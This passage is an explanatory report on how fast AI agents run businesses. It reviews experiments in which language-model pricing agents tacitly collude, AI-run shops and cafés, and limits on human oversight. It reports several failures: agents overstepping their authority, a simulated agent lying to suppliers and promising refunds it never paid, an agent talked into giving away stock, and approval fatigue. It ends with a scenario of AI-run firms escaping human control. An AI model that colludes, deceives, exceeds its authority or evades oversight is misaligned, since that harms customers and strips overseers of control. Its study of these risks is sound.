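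| Type of market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| All stations together | About 15% higher after adoption |
| A single station with no local rival | No increase found |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase found |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Software that merely forecast demand better should have helped stations without rivals too, so it probably had its effect by weakening competition. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The higher margins suggest that this quick matching discouraged stations from cutting prices, though a customer who saw only the quick cuts might take them for intense rivalry.

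The effect on the price at the pump was much smaller than 40 percent. If a hypothetical station charges €1.50 a litre and keeps 10 cents of it, a 40 percent higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3 percent, to the price.

The study can't fully separate speed from everything else the software did. It identifies adopters partly by their faster reactions, but the same programs may also have learned from past sales and chosen better prices. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same product, its design could have helped them coordinate.

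In Brown and MacKay's models, one fast firm can raise prices by itself, but in Germany margins rose only when every station in a small market adopted the software. This looks more like collusion, or like two firms with fixed rules. Unequal speeds may still have had an effect too small to detect. Harrington points out that petrol stations often change prices several times a day anyway, so the software may have given its first adopters less of a lead than retailer A has over retailers that reprice weekly.

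### Programs that learn to avoid price wars

Pricing programs can also learn to charge high prices without being told to. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and gradually learns to estimate the long-run profit from each. In a simulated market, two competing Q-learning programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They punished price cuts by charging lower prices, then gradually returned to the higher ones.

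There were good reasons to doubt that real firms would behave this way. Q-learning programs need a long and expensive training period, and a competitor can easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, which don't need special training to set prices, would reach the same result. Their main experiment worked as follows:

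1. Two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent knew its own costs but not how demand depended on price.
2. Before each decision, an agent received up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes that it had written in the previous period.
3. Fish and colleagues told it to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.
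4. Half of the 42 runs repeated the importance of profit in the instructions. The other half mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually brings more sales.

For a product that costs $1 to supply, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level. The instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices than the other set, with total profits close to the maximum and some prices above $1.92. A firm could therefore raise its prices by using instructions that seemed harmless.

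Fish and colleagues then investigated why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. These results are better evidence than the written explanations alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions. But concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since the plans rarely mentioned them.

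Fish and colleagues ran the original experiments in December 2023 and January 2024 and later obtained similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Their findings also held when demand was noisy or differed between the firms.

### How fragile are the high prices?

Two copies of the same agent with the same goal and data are more alike than most competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made the agents differ in various ways. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, and told some agents to care about long-run profits and others only about immediate ones.

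| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

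The agents had the most trouble keeping prices high when they faced many competitors or a different type of program. Using a smaller model for one agent made little difference, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. The result for unequal data fits the theory of collusion, since an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, but their results suggest that differences between firms weaken the effect rather than eliminate it, as customers would still notice an increase of 7 or 10 percent.

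Fish and colleagues found that their results held when firms used different pricing agents, which seems to conflict with this. But the two studies varied different things, and in Keppo and colleagues' own tests some differences mattered far more than others. Neither study can show which combinations real firms will choose. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data because firms only recently began using language models for pricing.

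The design of the agent also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets every customer. In this market, conventional learning programs usually end up charging close to cost. Prices had reached the competitive region after 10 million periods in 25 of the 28 pairings the researchers tested.

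Language models didn't always follow this pattern. Agents that repriced every period using both firms' full price history could keep prices high when they faced each other. Other agents revised their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 periods, using a summary of past results, and their prices moved towards the competitive level.

The experiment doesn't establish that more frequent decisions weaken competition. The slower agents also saw less detailed information and chose a set of probabilities for different prices instead of a single price, and any of these differences could have caused the result. A cleaner test would change only how often the agents decide.

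Speed made competition fiercer in some of Bichler and colleagues' other markets. Conventional programs experiment for a long time, often at prices well above cost. A language model that adapted faster could undercut them and take their customers, so it made more profit by charging less. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, so speed helped most against a slower rival, as it did in the race between traders.

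These experiments all count time in periods, and how often firms reprice determines how long a period lasts. The 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' experiment would take almost six years if firms repriced weekly, but less than two weeks if they repriced hourly. The conventional programs in Bichler and colleagues' experiment needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle at competitive prices when they learned only from their own profits. Even 100,000 periods would take more than 11 years if firms repriced hourly, and about ten weeks if they repriced every minute. But a small shop would make few sales in a minute, so it would learn much less from each period than the simulated firms did.

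## How fast do AI agents run a business today?

AI agents read and write much faster than people, but the real businesses they run today are not noticeably fast, and most have struggled to make money. The simulated firms in the pricing experiments only had to choose a price. A real shop also needs stock, staff, permits and customers, and most of these arrive at the same pace whether a person or an AI is in charge.

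### Fast writing, slower work

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Commercial models commonly write very roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second, and can run much faster on specialised chips. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 English words a second, or 4,500 a minute. An office worker types perhaps 40 words a minute and reads about 240, so the model writes more than 100 times faster than the worker types and about 19 times faster than the worker reads.

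A firm can also run many agents at once. Bohnsack and de Wet note that Swan AI's sales software can approach thousands of potential customers in parallel, which a human sales team could hardly afford to do. If 20 agents wrote continuously at 75 words a second, the firm would need 375 full-time readers to keep up. Extra agents let a firm make more decisions in a day, but they don't make any one decision faster.

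An agent usually takes much longer to make a decision than its model takes to write one response. Suppose an agent choosing a supplier calls its model 30 times. Each time, the model writes 400 words, mostly reasoning that nobody else reads, and the agent then waits five seconds for a website or database to respond. Each round takes a little over ten seconds, so the decision takes about five minutes. A model that wrote twice as fast would save only about 80 seconds, because the agent spends nearly half the time waiting for other software.

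One well-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates for each model. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Despite its name, the time horizon doesn't measure how fast the model works, and it would be the same whether the model needed ten minutes or six hours for each task.

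Failures and checking delay usable results. Suppose an agent attempts a task in ten minutes that would take a person four hours. It succeeds half the time, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each attempt. If the checks are reliable and every attempt has the same chance of success, a correct result takes two attempts on average, or an hour, two-thirds of which is checking. The agent works 24 times as fast as a person, but the firm gets a correct result only four times as fast.

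### A shop in an office

*Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the best-documented trials of an agent in business, an office shop that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

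Claudius lost money. It was quick to find suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but Anthropic also describes a series of expensive mistakes:

- When customers started asking for metal cubes, the agent quoted prices without doing any research and sold cubes for less than it had paid.
- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent merely promised to bear the request in mind.
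- For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.
- It offered Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, then began offering them again within days.

The discount episode suggests that fast firms don't always learn quickly. Claudius got prompt feedback and could change any price at once, but it didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. A language model's training normally doesn't continue while it works. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent kept notes. The agent could easily repeat a mistake if the lesson wasn't in its notes or it didn't look it up.

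The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, check suppliers' websites in a browser and collect a customer's money before placing an order. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

One of the changes that helped most made the agent slower. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then told it to check both before replying. Prices rose and the promised waits grew longer, but they were more realistic. If a cube costs $50 and an agent offers it for $40 within five seconds, the agent loses $10 on every sale. It would do better to spend two minutes finding out the cost, even if a few impatient customers gave up.

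Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25, which was about $64 too low. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

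People still did much of the work, delivering the goods and stacking the shelves. Anthropic also withheld payment tools from the agent, Claudius, so it had to consult a person before every purchase. However quickly it found a supplier, it had to wait until somebody was available to approve the order.

Employees also had to stop the agents from making bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until someone mentioned a 1958 American law against such contracts. Claudius tried to recruit an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

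Many of the customers were trying to trick the agent, which made the trial harder than ordinary trading. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine, they persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A quick and tireless agent may be especially vulnerable to such tricks, because a customer whose first argument fails can try 20 more in the same afternoon, while a human shopkeeper would probably stop replying.

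Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business run by a language model. In a simulation, goods that take three days to arrive can appear at the next step, so an agent can get through months of trading without waiting for anyone. Andon Labs also has a version in which rival agents run competing machines and can undercut each other or keep prices high, as in the collusion experiments. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the agent in the vending simulation promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to bargain with them. Simulated profits can therefore include gains that a real shop might later lose through angry customers or legal claims.

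### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The agent decided to sell books, candles, games and household goods, and named the shop Andon Market. In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent has subordinate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026).

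Luna worked quickly when it could do a task online or by phone. Its job advertisements were live within five minutes, according to a company account relayed by Claw Times. It also found painters online and gave them instructions by phone. But it failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day, and had to contact its new employees at the last minute to persuade one to come in. People at Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits.

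In one case, Luna, an AI store manager, was very slow to act on information it already had. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting its own policy. An agent could check a timesheet every minute and still be slow to act if it didn't remember what to do about lateness.

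The agent also slowed down some things that people already did well. Customers had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they wanted to buy, though a clerk at the counter could have taken their money sooner. When a reporter from the news site SFGate asked for an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

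The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That estimate looks too low unless it refers to earnings after the cost of the goods. Rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk working eight hours at an assumed $20 an hour would cost another $160, which leaves $90 for everything else. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and sales were well below the cost of the AI model's tokens.

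At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for serving food and for outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes the café as looking like any other neighbourhood café, with human baristas, sandwiches and cinnamon buns.

Mona's early orders were odd. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

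An early report, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, presented the café as a success, but the success didn't last. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Many of the early customers may have come only once, out of curiosity.

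The token bill raises doubts about how cheap machine decisions are. If nine customers spend $8 each, the café takes in $72 in a day. At 4 cents per decision, the figure used earlier for a pricing agent, Mona would have to make 1,800 decisions to spend that much on tokens. Either its decisions cost far more than 4 cents, or it makes a very large number of them for nine customers. An agent that manages a whole business may have to reread a long history of messages and orders before it acts, and those tokens cost money even when nothing has changed. A busier café could spread the expense over more sales.

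These losses don't prove that an agent is a worse manager than a person. Many new shops run by people lose money too, and Andon Labs didn't open an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Its founders didn't expect the San Francisco store to make much money and wanted to find out where agents fail. Project Vend also improved considerably within a year, so one model's mistakes don't reliably predict the next model's. But faster management didn't solve the basic problem at either public business, which was too few paying customers.

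### What a trading agent leaves to other software

Trading seems a natural occupation for a fast agent, but the language model may not be the part that acts quickly. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, examined four agents that traded on live market prices between February and August 2026. Their own company, Hygentra AI, runs the agents. About 18 percent of the 2,627 trades involved real orders, and the rest were simulations. The agents divide the work as follows:

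1. People choose a strategy and set risk limits, including a maximum of five open positions for each agent.
2. Within these limits, the model chooses what to trade and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. It also sets a target price for taking a profit and a stop price for cutting a loss.
3. A conventional program, which Naja and colleagues call the engine, places the order. It also closes the position, for example when the price reaches the target or the stop.

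This arrangement makes sense because a price can fall past a stop price in less time than a model needs to write a paragraph. The model decides in advance what should happen at each price, and a simple program can then respond without waiting for it. But the agent depends on that program. Between 13 and 25 August, a configuration setting disabled the engine's automatic stops and profit-taking, so the stop price the model chose couldn't protect the agent.

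The agents held their positions for hours or days, far longer than a high-frequency trader would. The busiest made 1,507 trades, held them for a median of 2.9 hours and lost an average of 0.043 percent per trade after fees. The least busy made 178 trades, held them for a median of 57 hours and gained an average of 0.836 percent per trade. Fees were 0.09 percent per completed trade, so the busiest agent would have gained about 0.047 percent per trade without them. Its forecasts were slightly useful, but trading on them so often earned too little per trade to cover the fees.

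The four agents followed different strategies, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent should trade less often. The figures are averages per trade rather than returns on an investor's account, and Hygentra has a commercial interest in making its agents look good. Still, the busiest agent's fees illustrate how a small charge per decision can turn a profit into a loss.

### When the first offer wins

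Microsoft researchers studied a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace (2025), in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, even when a better one followed. According to the researchers, this gave response speed 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality.

Suppose a customer needs a plumber. One firm's agent replies in one second and offers to do the job for $200. Another replies in 20 seconds and offers the same work for $150. A buying agent that accepts the first offer saves its customer 19 seconds but costs her an extra $50. If most buying agents did this, the cheaper firm would have more reason to spend money on answering faster and less reason to keep its price down. Sellers would then compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do, even though plumbing doesn't require such fast replies.

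The buying agents create this race, and they could end it by gathering offers for a minute, putting them in random order and then comparing them. A seller that answered in one second would then have no advantage over one that took 20. The experiment used models available in 2025, and later ones may compare offers more carefully. But as long as some buying agents have this bias, a seller can profit from answering faster without serving anyone better.

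### What happens when only one stage gets faster

When AI speeds up one stage of work, little of the gain may reach the customer. In software development, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, while software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not increase to match. Before a product is released, somebody also has to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what doesn't work.

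Computer engineers have a formula for this effect, known as Amdahl's law. If a firm does a share s of its work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180 percent means that k is 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30 percent if coding had originally taken about 36 percent of the total time. With that share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by at most about 56 percent. Other readings of the figures are possible, since 180 percent is the top of a range and programmers may also have produced more code that wasn't worth releasing.

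Faster work at one stage can make the whole process slower. Suppose a reviewer needs 45 minutes to check each change to a program, so she can review ten in a 7.5-hour day. Her colleagues used to submit eight changes a day, and she reviewed each one the same day. With AI agents, they submit 12. The queue grows by two changes a day and reaches 40 after 20 working days. A new change then waits four days for review, so it reaches users later than it did before the programmers started using agents.

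### One order, from decision to delivery

In a business that sells physical goods, steps outside the software may take up an even larger share of the time. The table traces a café's order for more coffee beans, first with a human manager and then with an AI agent. The times are invented, but none is unusual.

| Step | Human manager | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that beans are running low | 5 hours | 1 minute |
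| Compare suppliers and write the order | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Wait for a person to approve the payment | – | 2 hours |
| Wait for the supplier to confirm | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Wait for the supplier to pack and deliver | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Unpack the beans and put them on the shelf | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 75 hours | About 69 hours |

The agent makes the decision in six minutes instead of eight hours, which is 80 times faster, but the beans reach the shelf only about 8 percent sooner. Removing the café's approval step would raise the saving to about 11 percent. A better agent could not save much more than that, because the supplier, the delivery driver and the barista take the other 67 hours.

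Mistakes also take longer to discover when a decision has a physical result. A shop can correct a wrong price online within seconds of noticing it. But an agent might order eggs for a café that has no stove, a mistake that a person who had seen the kitchen would probably not make. The agent may get no sign of trouble until the eggs arrive and a barista asks how to cook them, and by then it could have placed several more orders based on the same misunderstanding.

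An agent can shorten some of the waiting by asking many suppliers at once. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of Andon Market's agent, complains of vendors who stop replying. If each supplier has a 30 percent chance of answering within a day, a shop that contacts ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one answer in that time. Writing the nine extra messages takes an agent almost no effort. But if every shop did the same, each supplier would receive ten times as many enquiries, most of which would lead to no sale. Suppliers with human staff would probably reply more slowly or ignore more enquiries.

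These methods help less with permits. An agent may complete an application for outdoor seating in ten minutes, but an official still has to examine it, and sending it ten times won't speed up the review. If the review takes four weeks, the café can't serve anyone outside until then. Customers also limit the pace, because an agent can't make people hungry more often, and a business with few customers learns slowly.

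Some of these delays would shrink if other firms also used agents. If the coffee supplier's agent confirmed the order in a minute, the total in the table would fall from about 69 hours to 51. That would save the café three times as much time as its own automation did. A fast firm still has to wait for the slower firms it deals with, so the pace of competition may depend on how many firms along a supply chain adopt agents and how many of their remaining steps involve deliveries, baking or signatures.

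Companies that sell software or information don't have to wait for deliveries. Swan AI is closer to this case than any shop is, but the client's own salespeople still have to attend the meetings that its agents book. If the agents booked 40 meetings a day and each salesperson could hold eight, the client would need five salespeople. A buyer might still take a week to discuss the contract with her colleagues.

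## Can people oversee decisions made faster than they can follow?

People can oversee a business that decides faster than they can follow, but they can't check every decision. They can set limits beforehand, inspect a small share of the decisions, or use other software to monitor the AI agents. Each method lets some mistakes through, and competition may push firms to drop even the checks that work.

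### How many decisions can a person review?

Suppose a retailer's agents make 2,000 decisions an hour about prices, refunds and stock. Software sends 2 percent of them to a person, who needs three minutes for each. That makes 40 reviews an hour, or 120 minutes of work, so two reviewers are busy all the time. In general, the firm needs

D × s × m/60

reviewers, where D is the number of decisions per hour, s is the share that goes to a person and m is the number of minutes per review. If the agents speed up to 20,000 decisions an hour, the firm needs 20 reviewers. It can manage with two only if it cuts the review share to 0.2 percent.

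Two reviewers are too few even at the slower pace, because decisions arrive unevenly and reviewers with no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. If requests arrive at random and review times vary as much as standard queueing models assume, a third reviewer would cut the average wait to about 80 seconds. The firm would then be paying three reviewers who are each idle for a third of the day.

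Reviewing a smaller share of decisions is harmless only if the software picks the right ones for people to review. Suppose one decision in 200 is harmful, and two reviewers can together check 40 decisions an hour. At the slower pace of 2,000 decisions an hour, ten are harmful, and the reviewers could in principle check all ten. At 20,000 an hour, 100 are harmful, and 60 of them would go unreviewed even if the software selected perfectly.

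*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that it gets worse with more agents because their activity compounds. A firm may not notice, since reviewers can stop reading carefully long before anything goes wrong.

Three minutes per review may also be too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how much a supervisor has to follow, including an agent's written reasoning, changes of plan, tool use and exchanges with other software. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, can be practically impossible to answer. If each review took six minutes, the retailer would need twice as many reviewers.

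### How much damage happens before someone stops it?

A person on the loop doesn't delay any decisions, but a fault does damage until she notices it and acts. The loss is roughly

decisions per hour × loss per decision × hours to notice and act

If a faulty agent loses $5 on each of 2,000 decisions an hour, and its supervisor takes half an hour to notice the fault and stop the agent, the firm loses $5,000. At 20,000 decisions an hour, the same delay costs the firm $50,000. To keep the loss at $5,000, the supervisor would have to stop the agent within three minutes.

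A fault that affected only one decision in ten would cost a tenth as much per hour, but it would be harder to notice, so it might last longer. Trading losses can grow far faster than this retailer's. The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, when its faulty software sent out unintended orders.

A firm can limit the damage from bad decisions if it can undo them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent). Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A retailer's decisions might be harder to reverse, but if the same share of its 20,000 decisions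 an hour were irreversible, eight people could review all 160 at three minutes each.

### Do people notice the mistakes they see?

The workload calculation assumes that a reviewer who looks at a harmful decision will recognise the harm. Automation bias makes this less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, the bias has led people to miss problems that an automated system failed to flag and to follow the system's incorrect advice. The report cites similar evidence for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

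Evidence of automation bias is more mixed than warnings about it often suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. Several of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

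A buyer who knows the coffee trade may well catch an absurd order for beans, but she may miss it if it is the 200th order she reviews that afternoon. People, like the operator of the Uber test car, find it hard to stay alert when a system rarely fails.

Supervisors may also lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets at the work she must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also warn that careless approvals could affect later models, because developers commonly train models on human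 feedback. Their position paper draws on studies of many kinds of automation. Its case about agents is plausible, but it does not measure how quickly their supervisors lose skill.

Laws and company rules often assume that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that requiring oversight can do harm by creating a false sense of security and by letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for a bad algorithm. A firm could avoid responsibility in the same way by naming a manager as the approver of 10,000 price changes a day, so that she would take the blame for decisions she couldn't check.

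### What do users of AI agents actually approve?

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show how carefully users review them, because most of the requested actions are probably safe. If 97 percent were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent.

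An experiment described in the same article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action before it takes effect, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

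The classifier stopped 800 commands that people had approved, and people stopped six that the classifier had let through. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding a person to the automated check would have achieved almost nothing for this task.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, like the online workers in many studies of automation bias. Programmers protecting their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

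Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

Longer sessions made the testers worse. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two systems. One asks its reviewer five times, and she reads each request carefully. The other asks about every routine action, and by the 300th request its reviewer approves a malicious one without thinking. That paper models fatigue instead of testing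 people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off:

- If an agent asks about everything, the dangerous command is certain to reach the user, who stops it about 5 percent of the time.
- If software forwards only suspicious commands, the user gets few requests and stops about 17 percent of the dangerous ones that reach her.

The selective system is safer if it forwards the dangerous command at least 30 percent of the time, assuming the number of requests caused the decline. Even the better of the two reviewers misses the dangerous command most of the time.

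Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. These users apparently found the check annoying, and no competitor forced them to remove it.

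People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's earlier study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for newer users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes this as a sign that oversight changes form rather than disappears as people gain experience.

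That reading is reasonable but somewhat generous, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Oversight was also less common on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that among its business customers, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

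The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is slow enough for a person to follow. The same habit of watching and interrupting would work much less well for a retailer whose agents made 20,000 decisions an hour, or 250 every 45 seconds.

### Why would a firm remove a check that works?

Some firms may remove a check because it costs more than the mistakes it prevents, but rivalry can also lead them to remove one that is worth keeping. For example, the two firms that compete for a $1,000 opportunity each day both start with a person approving every response, so they are equally fast and each earns $500 a day on average. If one firm drops the approval step, it always responds before a rival that keeps it, but its mistakes cost it $200 a day.

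| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | $500 | $0 |
| Firm drops the check | $800 | $300 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $300 more by dropping the check. If both drop it, they are equally fast again and each earns $300, which is $200 less than when they started. Both would prefer that everyone kept the check, but neither gains by keeping it alone.

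The result changes if mistakes are expensive enough. If they cost $600 a day, a firm that dropped the check would earn $400 if its rival kept it and lose $100 if its rival didn't, so both would keep it. This holds as long as mistakes cost a firm more than $500 a day, the value of winning the other half of the opportunities. Only costs the firm itself bears affect this decision. If customers bore $400 of the $600, the firm would drop the check, as in the first case. Rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes could therefore strongly affect whether firms keep their checks.

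The pressure is much weaker where speed brings no advantage over rivals. A bakery that has a person approve its flour orders doesn't lose flour to a competitor that has dropped this check, though it may still drop the check itself to save time. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check completed about 25 percent more code changes than others, although keener or more skilled programmers may have adopted it first.

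### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch took this reasoning to an extreme in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Its main story, which he calls the production web, runs as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and let it do most of their work.
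2. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones negotiate faster and increasingly trade with each other.
3. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to understand what the companies are doing.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful, and the companies' overwhelmed boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content.
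5. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing goals that will harm them, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

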